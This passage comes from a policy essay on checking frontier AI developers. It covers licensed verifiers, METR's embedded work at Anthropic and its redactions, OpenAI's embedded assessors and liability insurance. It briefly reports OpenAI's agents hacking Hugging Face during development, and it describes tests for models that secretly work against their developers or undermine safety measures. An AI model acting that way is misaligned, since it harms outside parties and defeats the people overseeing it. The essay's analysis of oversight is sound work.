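Weil thinks the arrangement will reward leniency. Developers will look for a lenient IVO, and IVOs will compete for their business by being lenient, much as issuers shopped for generous credit ratings. Supporters of IVOs answer that the government can revoke the licence of any IVO that is too lenient. Weil argues that this brings back the problem private verification was meant to solve, because officials would have to be able to second-guess an IVO's technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government could build a body able to do that, it would have much less need to use private firms.

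King thinks IVOs will also want to protect their reputations, because no developer will want one that is known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. This is a good reason to expect IVOs to be efficient, but a developer could want all of this and still prefer an IVO that rarely says no. A reputation for strictness is valuable only if developers need to convince someone else. Some probably do, since business customers and investors may read the redacted reports and ask why a developer chose an IVO that had missed serious problems elsewhere. But the law requires developers to have an IVO whether or not anyone trusts it, so even a poorly regarded one could find clients.

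The reply about expertise is stronger, because checking an assessment can be easier than carrying one out. An official who couldn't design a good test for hacking ability might still notice that an IVO had promised 500 hours of expert testing and done 50. The bill would make this kind of check possible, because each IVO would have to submit a plan of its methods to get a licence and could lose the licence for not following it. Officials could also compare reports from different IVOs and ask why one of them never found a serious weakness. The government might manage this with a few dozen capable people, while the IVOs hired many more at salaries it couldn't match.

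However, some of the Under Secretary's other duties are much harder. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure the models it assesses have acceptable safeguards. Officials must also recognise when new technology has made an IVO's methods obsolete. Both tasks require nearly as much expertise as judging the models directly. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences, but many people with enough expertise will have worked for developers or IVOs.

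The number of organisations the government has to watch also wouldn't fall by much. If six developers hired three or four IVOs, officials would police those three or four firms instead of the six developers. Any saving would depend on checking the IVOs' work being easier than doing it.

Weil's point about pressure from powerful firms is harder to answer. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, whose office would have no separate board like the PCAOB's. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a technical finding, but an IVO might doubt that the government would revoke its licence for approving a politically favoured company's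 model, and a strict IVO might fear losing its licence for rejecting it.

Even so, Weil's argument doesn't show that IVOs would be worse than no outside check. A lenient IVO with full access might still find problems that the developer had missed, and its report would give officials information they lack today. Weil would keep private verification but give the job to insurers, who would have to pay for some of their mistakes.

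### Evidence that would settle the argument

Much of the dispute is about the size of q. One could measure it by checking how much more often developers drop their IVO after a harsh report, but this would take a long time. Suppose six developers each receive two reports a year, half of them harsh, and developers drop their IVO after 30% of harsh reports and 10% of mild ones. A study would need about 60 reports of each kind, or ten years of data, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

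Second assessments would give an answer sooner. The Under Secretary could pick some developers at random and order another IVO, also chosen at random, to assess them without seeing the first report. If the IVOs that developers chose kept finding fewer weaknesses than the randomly chosen ones, Weil would be right about selection. This would be like comparing Moody's and S&P's grades for the same bonds, and even a dozen pairs of reports could reveal a large bias. If the two sets of reports were equally strict, supporters would have good evidence that reputation and licences were working. But the second IVO would need to have no chance of winning the developer as a client, or it might be lenient too.

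Researchers could test whether officials can police IVOs by giving the officials assessments with known defects. In some, the IVO would have skipped an important test, and in others it would have done every test but drawn too favourable a conclusion. If officials caught the skipped tests but missed the overly favourable conclusions, they could prevent careless work but would still need outside experts to detect biased judgement.

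Connecticut's pilot could provide some early evidence if enough companies take part. They will be able to choose from up to five approved IVOs, and their choices will show whether they prefer strict or lenient ones, provided the state publishes refusals as well as certificates. Illinois will have its first compulsory audits in 2028. If federal law leaves them in place, researchers could compare the auditors' findings with those of IVOs at the same developers.

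## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would depend on fees from the developers they assess. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, takes no cash from developers, so it can't lose a fee by upsetting one. Six of its staff now work inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But Anthropic decides whether they stay, and METR needs access to do this kind of work.

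An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo's example is an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose in development, long before a final test would have been run. Apollo's argument is sound, although it wants this kind of work for itself.

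### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members, who can publish without an Anthropic veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they use Anthropic's offices and equipment, and that the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic calls these redactions narrow and compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks.

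The loss of the veto is a real change. Earlier that year, three METR researchers had reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under the old terms, which let the company block publication or redact anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more cautiously, and readers can't tell whether that happened.

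Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. So the company chooses its evaluators and decides how much each may see and publish.

METR relies mainly on donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*. But it acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models.

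### What METR published on 5 November

In its first big assessment at Anthropic, METR examined how much faster the company's AI research had become. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting before the October announcement. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

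Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

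On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". An early warning threshold is a level of ability that a developer names in advance as a sign that a serious risk is getting closer.

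METR had read both the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", according to Brinsa. The public statement sounded much more confident than the company was, though it wasn't false. Outsiders know this only because METR could read both versions and publish the comparison.

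In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check it. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them on the same grounds.

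This defence deserves some weight, because if the hidden pages explain how to build AI faster, publishing them could increase the risk METR was there to measure. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and it had a commercial reason to remove the same material. The redactions also don't look very narrow, since both November documents from METR describe Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information.

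### Did METR pull its punches?

An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), called METR an "independent monitoring group". METR's record gives that description some support.

The best evidence is a May 2026 review in which METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that without that evidence it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

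Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR updated its review to match. METR published both versions of the review and advised people to read the original. Financial auditors rarely do anything like this. When they find a mistake, the company usually corrects its accounts before the auditor signs, without investors hearing about it.

In November, METR also disclosed two facts that an assessor mainly trying to please its host would have left out. Anthropic had called off, before METR had reached any conclusion, a planned check on how the company divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. A member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer.

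These reviews are limited evidence of METR's independence, though, because METR ended up agreeing in each one that the risk was low. An independent evaluator would also have agreed if the risk really was low, so this doesn't count against METR. But nobody has seen what happens when METR concludes that one of Anthropic's models is too dangerous to keep using, which is when pressure from the company would be strongest.

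Anthropic may not have minded the headline finding either. Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. An outside estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast supports that argument. The comments on the threshold and on the private report are better evidence of independence, because they contradicted something Anthropic had published.

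Ajeya Cotra, a METR evaluator writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish enough of their evidence for outside scientists to form their own views. Otherwise nobody can tell a good investigation from a poor one, and a company can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The November assessment only partly meets this standard. METR did the next best thing by listing what it had seen but couldn't describe. This shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to take METR's word for how the hidden evidence fits together, which METR admits isn't ideal.

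### What METR could lose

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who hope for future access may soften their findings. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the group's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of an earlier pilot, though not necessarily its findings. One result was a "silent exit option" that let a company drop out quietly.

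An option like that can make the overall results misleading even if every published sentence is true. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. Similarly, New York employers can pay for a bias audit and then not post it. METR was stricter about the text itself. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice and didn't ask for their approval.

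In the first section's inequality, V was the value of keeping a paying client. For METR, V is mostly the value of access, which can also be worth money. Suppose donors would give 20% less if Anthropic shut METR out, because they are partly funding its view from the inside. On $71 million, V would be $14.2 million. If a harsh report raised the chance of exclusion by ten percentage points, leniency would be worth $1.42 million to METR. But donors are also paying for honesty. If being exposed as lenient would cost METR the whole $71 million, METR would gain from leniency only if the chance of exposure was below 2%. The equivalent figure for the fee-paid auditor in the first section's example was 5%.

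These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an evaluator funded by donations could have less reason to be lenient than one funded by fees, while still having some. The redactions matter so much because an assessor is much less likely to be caught being lenient if nobody can see its evidence. Hiding the evidence could easily cut a 2% chance of exposure to 1%.

METR works with several developers, so it could survive losing one. But if it criticized one developer, the others might become less willing to work with it. Cowle and Rowe found that audit firms seemed to grow more slowly after reporting flaws in a client's controls. The risk may be greater for METR because there are far fewer frontier developers than public companies.

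### Friends, funders and job offers

The blogger SE Gyges has written the most hostile account of the arrangement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), and answers "No" in the subtitle. The first of Gyges's several reasons is social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that accountants would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

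This is a serious objection. In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people's judgements drifted towards whichever side they worked for, however they were paid, and friendship could plausibly have the same effect. METR could deal with much of this by keeping people with close ties off the relevant work and publishing its rule for doing so. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR for conflicts, which would cost little compared with $71 million.

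The point about money is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of a research centre funded by Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. METR has mostly cut that tie, but according to Gyges its recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

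If that grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of the total, and METR could survive losing it. The more worrying possibility is that most of METR's potential donors move in the same circles and hold similar views about Anthropic. An evaluator can guess what would displease a funder with a stake in Anthropic without being told. But unlike an issuer paying for a credit rating, people who give money to reduce the risks of AI presumably want to hear about those risks.

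Gyges also objects to the free tokens, which METR could in principle sell for millions of dollars. METR used the tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data for the assessment. If Anthropic stopped supplying them, METR could buy tokens with its donors' money, but it couldn't buy back its access inside the company. METR therefore seems to depend much less on the tokens than on the access.

Evaluators handle job moves more loosely than accountants do. American audit rules require an auditor who enters job talks with a client to leave that client's audit. METR instead had a colleague without the conflict review the work of the person who received Anthropic's offer. That is better than nothing, and METR disclosed it voluntarily. But AI safety is a small field, and developers usually pay far more than non-profits. Many evaluators will therefore know that the company they are assessing could be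 their next employer, as the inspectors of KPMG's audits knew about KPMG.

Another critic, Joe Bak-Coleman, also objects to the evaluators' funders and to staff moving between evaluators and developers. Bak-Coleman finds gaps in AEF-1, a standard that evaluators have written for themselves. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. A common minimum is useful because an evaluator can point to it when a developer offers worse terms. But no regulator enforces AEF-1, and an organisation that helps write its own conflict-of-interest rules will find it hard to ban arrangements it already depends on. Accountants were in a similar position until 2002, because they largely reviewed one another.

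### Six people and no power to compel

Gyges's other two objections are about how much METR can do. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Two and a half full-time evaluators working for eleven weeks comes to about 1,100 hours. KPMG spent over 40,000 hours on one audit of Silicon Valley Bank and still missed the main problem. The comparison is a little unfair because METR was answering a much narrower question, but it gives a sense of how little of a company six people can watch.

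A small team can deter bad behaviour if it can look anywhere without warning. The engineers in Gujarat re-measured only a fifth of auditors' readings, but this worked because the plants and auditors couldn't choose which fifth. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and it did call off the check on computing. So METR lacks both the staff to look at everything and the power to choose freely what it looks at. I think the second problem is larger.

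Anthropic grants the access voluntarily and could end it tomorrow without breaking any law, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges accuses METR of going along with Amodei's comparison to bank supervision. METR has a fair reply, because it had already stated in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

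### Accenture, which Anthropic pays

Anthropic's deal with Accenture has the familiar conflict of interest because Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither was available yet.

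Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator can't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm that has built much of its work around Anthropic's software is at least close to that kind of dependence. Anthropic, in turn, wouldn't want to offend so large a customer.

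Accenture's size offers less protection than it seems to. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, the resulting $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of revenue. The firm as a whole would have little reason to risk its reputation for that. But Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Arthur Andersen's revenue. As at Andersen, the people who run the Anthropic account have much more at stake in it than the firm does.

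### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The Chinese financial site 金融界 described their tasks in *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026):

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| METR | Look for abnormal behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far that internal tests and monitoring may have missed |
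| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers or try to undermine safety measures, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | Examine OpenAI's own safety tests and judge how well they detect deception, manipulation and other misconduct |
| Goodfire | Study signals inside the models during training, look for abnormal behaviour and help to improve the models |

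Transluce's task is unusual and valuable because it can show that OpenAI has been asking too narrow a question, which re-running the same tests would never do. Goodfire's task raises a problem that Andersen had at Enron, because an assessor that helps improve a model may later have to judge its own work.

The assessors get as much access to unreleased models, training data and internal monitoring records as their tasks require. They handle sensitive material in OpenAI's offices, on its equipment. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board can read the full reports, according to 金融界. Its members can therefore see what management removed, and they are outside management, though they too have a duty to the company. OpenAI's rules also cover disputes, the disclosure of conflicts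 and cooling-off periods.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the four assessors good picks and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced to. But he also points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, and reads this as a possible retreat from it.

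The assessments are also short. Transluce's team will spend six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which would be about 4,000 hours if all six were there full time. An assessor on a short pilot may hope for a longer engagement, and OpenAI will decide whether to offer one after reading the first report. A fixed term with no renewal would remove this incentive to please OpenAI, but it would also waste what the assessors had learned about the company.

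OpenAI did agree to one useful protection, which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses a request, Apollo could at least tell the public that the assessment was incomplete. METR's right to disclose redactions at Anthropic works the same way. An honest company gives up little by granting these rights, so a refusal would suggest that the developer has something to hide.

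### How much assurance this gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for judging such arrangements. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at about this level. AAL-2 auditors get deeper access and examine the company's practices as well as its systems. The higher levels move towards continuous checking, and an AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

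METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably falls between the first two levels. Over eleven weeks, METR saw internal data and talked to staff, which is more access than evaluators used to get. But it looked at only one question and relied on Anthropic's records, and Anthropic could say no. Nothing in the arrangement would reliably catch a company that kept a second set of figures. METR's conclusions are therefore very useful if Anthropic is broadly honest but perhaps mistaken, and much less useful if Anthropic isn't honest.

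The scale also separates an assessor's independence from how much it sees, which people arguing about fees tend to confuse. An assessor with no ties to a developer could still reach only AAL-1 because it saw too little, while Accenture could in principle reach AAL-2 even if it depended on Anthropic's money. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to keep paying for most audits, but with standard contract terms to limit the harm this does.

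Some people doubt that anyone can audit these companies yet. Cotra thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. On this view, evaluators should for now act more like scientists, forming hypotheses and gathering evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would make an evaluator's independence less important, because a second team could check the first team's results. METR's November judgement rested on interviews and on data that only Anthropic holds, so it would be hard to repeat without Anthropic's help.

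### The White House accord

Outside assessment will soon be nearly obligatory. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The White House deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December.

What the pledge requires depends mostly on the word "independent," which companies can interpret in very different ways. Anthropic counts both METR and Accenture as independent evaluators, although METR refuses its money and Accenture is paid by it. The words "or evaluators" also let a developer meet the pledge with a study of one narrow question and no overall verdict. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, even though the pilot falls short of what Altman had publicly promised two months earlier.

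A deadline a few weeks away also favours whichever evaluators are available. METR, with about 35 staff, is already working at two of the leading developers. Other developers that need to name an evaluator by the end of December will be choosing among small, understaffed non-profits and large consulting firms that want to sell them other services.

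## Insurers and governments as the auditor's client

METR takes no fees from developers but still needs their permission to examine their systems. Insurers and governments could also hire assessors, for reasons of their own. An insurer that covers harm caused by an AI system needs to know how likely that harm is. A government can send in its own experts at taxpayers' expense.

### Underwriters Laboratories

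Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, according to Weil. Electricity was new, and fire insurers lost money when it burned down buildings they covered, so they backed a laboratory that could tell them honestly which equipment was dangerous.

Weil thinks Underwriters Laboratories (UL) earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks the tests stay strict because buyers are protecting themselves, and that people harmed by someone else's AI model can't protect themselves this way.

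Buyers' self-interest explains only part of UL's success. A fire that starts in one flat can spread to neighbours who didn't choose the faulty heater, and few shoppers know what UL's tests involve. Insurers and governments also insist on testing. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they work together on fire safety. A private body that fire insurers founded in 1896 writes model codes, local governments turn them into law, and insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them. For certain kinds of equipment, America's workplace safety regulator also requires employers to use products that an approved laboratory has tested.

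Testing that manufacturers pay for may therefore protect third parties if someone with power over the manufacturer demands a strict test. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of licensed AI verifiers. But around 1980, the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had deceived UL to get its circuit breakers approved.

Weil thinks car insurance is a better model for AI. Nearly every American state makes car owners insure against the harm they do to others, so insurers pay when a customer hits a pedestrian. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, even though pedestrians have no say in which cars drivers buy. The institute can get a car from any dealer, whereas an AI insurer would need a developer's cooperation to examine a model used only internally.

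### Weil's proposal

Under Weil's plan, the law would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge which models were safe. Insurers would do that, using their own specialists or hiring an evaluation firm.

The premium would depend on what an insurer can observe before anything goes wrong, such as how much computing power went into a model, how it did in safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, so a developer could save money by letting them see more. A policy would last a year and cover the whole company. A big change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment. The insurer could also make cover conditional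 on the developer fixing a problem.

Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Developers would not get immunity for buying insurance. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

The insurance has to be compulsory because a developer has little reason to insure against losses greater than its assets. If it owes $500 billion in damages and has $100 billion, it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $400 billion. Insuring that $400 billion would cost the developer money and mostly benefit the victims.

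This arrangement changes the inequality from the first section. An insurer loses money whenever a covered claim succeeds, even if nobody can show that its assessor was careless, whereas a lenient auditor loses money only if someone traces a false approval back to it. An insurer can still lose a customer by charging too much, so some pressure towards leniency remains. But an evaluator working for the insurer would have a client that wants an accurate assessment. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, professional auditors were somewhat stricter when they imagined working for an investor.

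### Where the premium stops tracking the risk

To see how far this incentive extends, suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy with a payout limit of $10 billion a year. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the fair premium is the average amount it expects to pay out. The developer's systems create two risks.

| Risk | Chance per year | Total loss | Average loss per year | Added to the fair premium |
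|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The catastrophe does 50 times as much harm on average as the accident but adds only half as much to the premium, because the insurer's loss stops at $10 billion. If the developer could remove either risk by spending $15 million a year, it would remove the risk of the accident, which would save it $20 million in premiums. It wouldn't remove the risk of the catastrophe, because that would save it only $10 million, even though it would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year.

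A real insurer would charge more than the fair premium for the catastrophe because it would have to keep money ready for a sudden $10 billion claim. But this surcharge would also depend on the $10 billion limit, not on the other $990 billion.

Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks and suggests ways to supplement them. One is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created an insurance system for nuclear power. The operators of every licensed reactor contribute to the cost of a nuclear accident, so each has a reason to care how safe the others are. If six AI developers each pledged $10 billion under a similar system, victims could collect $60 billion, or 6% of the loss in the hypothetical catastrophe.

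The government could also cover losses above a certain level, as the American government does for terrorism, up to $100 billion a year. This would help victims, but it wouldn't make developers more careful unless the government charged them for the risk. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. This is more promising because a company that has had a near miss still exists and can pay. But it works only if outsiders find out about near misses.

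Weil's best reply is that many precautions reduce both kinds of risk. Containing models better during testing would prevent incidents like OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and might also prevent a much worse escape. But other precautions matter mainly for catastrophes. Thorough tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, would do little to reduce the claims an insurer expects in an ordinary year.

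Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more optimistic about extreme risks. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he did the underlying research before he joined. He argues that insurers who knowingly cover a possible disaster invest in predicting and preventing it, because they could face a huge claim. American nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. By the 1970s, they were estimating one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

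That record is impressive, but it concerns how often serious incidents happen. The problem in the invented example is how much the worst incident costs, which an insurer has less reason to study when its payout is capped. Nuclear insurers also work alongside a public regulator that inspects the same plants.

### Whether insurers would judge AI well

Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims, and few exist for AI. CSIS gives examples of AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Insurers can learn little from the average of claims that vary this much. They also can't easily see how their customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

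Supporters of insurance can reasonably answer that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before there were any losses to learn from, as Weil points out. Trout adds that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply to see what goes wrong, which nobody could do with a reactor. He worries more about how quickly AI changes, since last year's claims may be a poor guide to the risks of next year's models.

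A single fault in a popular AI model could also lead thousands of businesses to file claims at once. Insurers can normally cover losses such as house fires because few customers have one in the same year. If 10,000 customers all rely on one model, the insurer's risk is closer to that of covering one very large customer.

In 2026, many insurers responded by trying to exclude AI from their standard business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers applied for permission, and state regulators approved over 80% of requests. W.R. Berkley proposed refusing any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because somebody said that AI was involved. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described the same trend in July. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026)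 reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, often without the policyholder checking.

AI may still be insurable despite these exclusions. AIG, one of the insurers that applied, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Insurers removed hacking from their ordinary policies before selling separate cover for it, and several companies now hope to do the same with AI. But the market for hacking cover took about 20 years to mature.

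Exclusions would be a bigger problem if the law required cover. Weil says the system is working if a developer slows down because it can't afford the premium. That is reasonable when the premium is high because the insurer has found a danger. But if every insurer refuses to offer cover because none understands the technology, careful developers have to stop as well as reckless ones. Trout suggests the government could then make insurers offer cover through a joint company, as they do for some nuclear risks.

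Competition can also push premiums too low. According to CSIS, law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff found that insurers covering cyberattacks competed on price and breadth of cover, and gave little attention to how well customers protected themselves. Trout replies that these insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections. They also make money overall, so their premiums must be roughly right on average, even if they don't distinguish well between careful and careless customers.

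Making a profit on average is less reassuring when disasters are rare. An insurer that ignored the 1% yearly risk in the invented example would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim from it. During that time it could charge less than more careful rivals and pay its managers bonuses. Insurers do pay for their own mistakes, as Weil says, but the people who made them may have retired by then.

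AIG's history shows how expensive such a mistake can be. Before 2008, its financial products division promised to cover losses on nearly $80 billion of complex securities, many of them tied to mortgages. In August 2007, the division's head told investors that he couldn't see a reasonable scenario in which it would lose even one dollar. A year later the US government had to rescue AIG, with support that eventually reached as much as $182 billion.

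The contracts were legally derivatives, not insurance, so AIG didn't have to keep the reserves that insurance regulators demand. Weil's plan would require ordinary solvency rules, which would have helped. But Ambac and MBIA, two regulated insurers, also lost heavily on mortgage securities. Like Merrill Lynch, they misjudged the risk despite having strong financial reasons to get it right. Having money at stake gives an assessor a reason to look hard, but not a good model of something that hasn't happened before.

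Insurers may also care more about lawsuits than about harm. Trout describes cases in which hacked companies' insurers sent in lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the companies, because a written record might prove negligence. This lowers the cost of claims but stops the companies from learning what went wrong. An insurer that found a serious flaw in an AI model could have the same reason not to record it. Weil's proposed duty to disclose assessments would help only if insurers still wrote them honestly. Trout proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes even when nobody can prove negligence, so that they would gain less by hiding evidence.

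### The cover on sale now

Insurers today sell AI policies mostly to businesses that use AI or build products with it. The German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million against wrong answers, poor performance and breaches of regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products.

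Some of these insurers already act a little like auditors. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgage applicants before insuring it, and Beazley makes customers answer questions about how they manage AI before covering them. So the basic mechanism in Weil's proposal exists, but the coverage limits are small. The largest is half of one percent of the $10 billion in the invented example.

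Frontier developers have more cover, though still not much for their size. OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Anthropic's insurance didn't pay for all of its copyright settlement. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

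Both companies have reportedly considered "captives", insurance companies they would own. Large firms often use captives to set money aside for claims, but a captive would defeat the purpose of Weil's plan, because the developer would own its assessor. A law that made insurance compulsory would need to ban captives or at least require an outside insurer to carry much of the risk.

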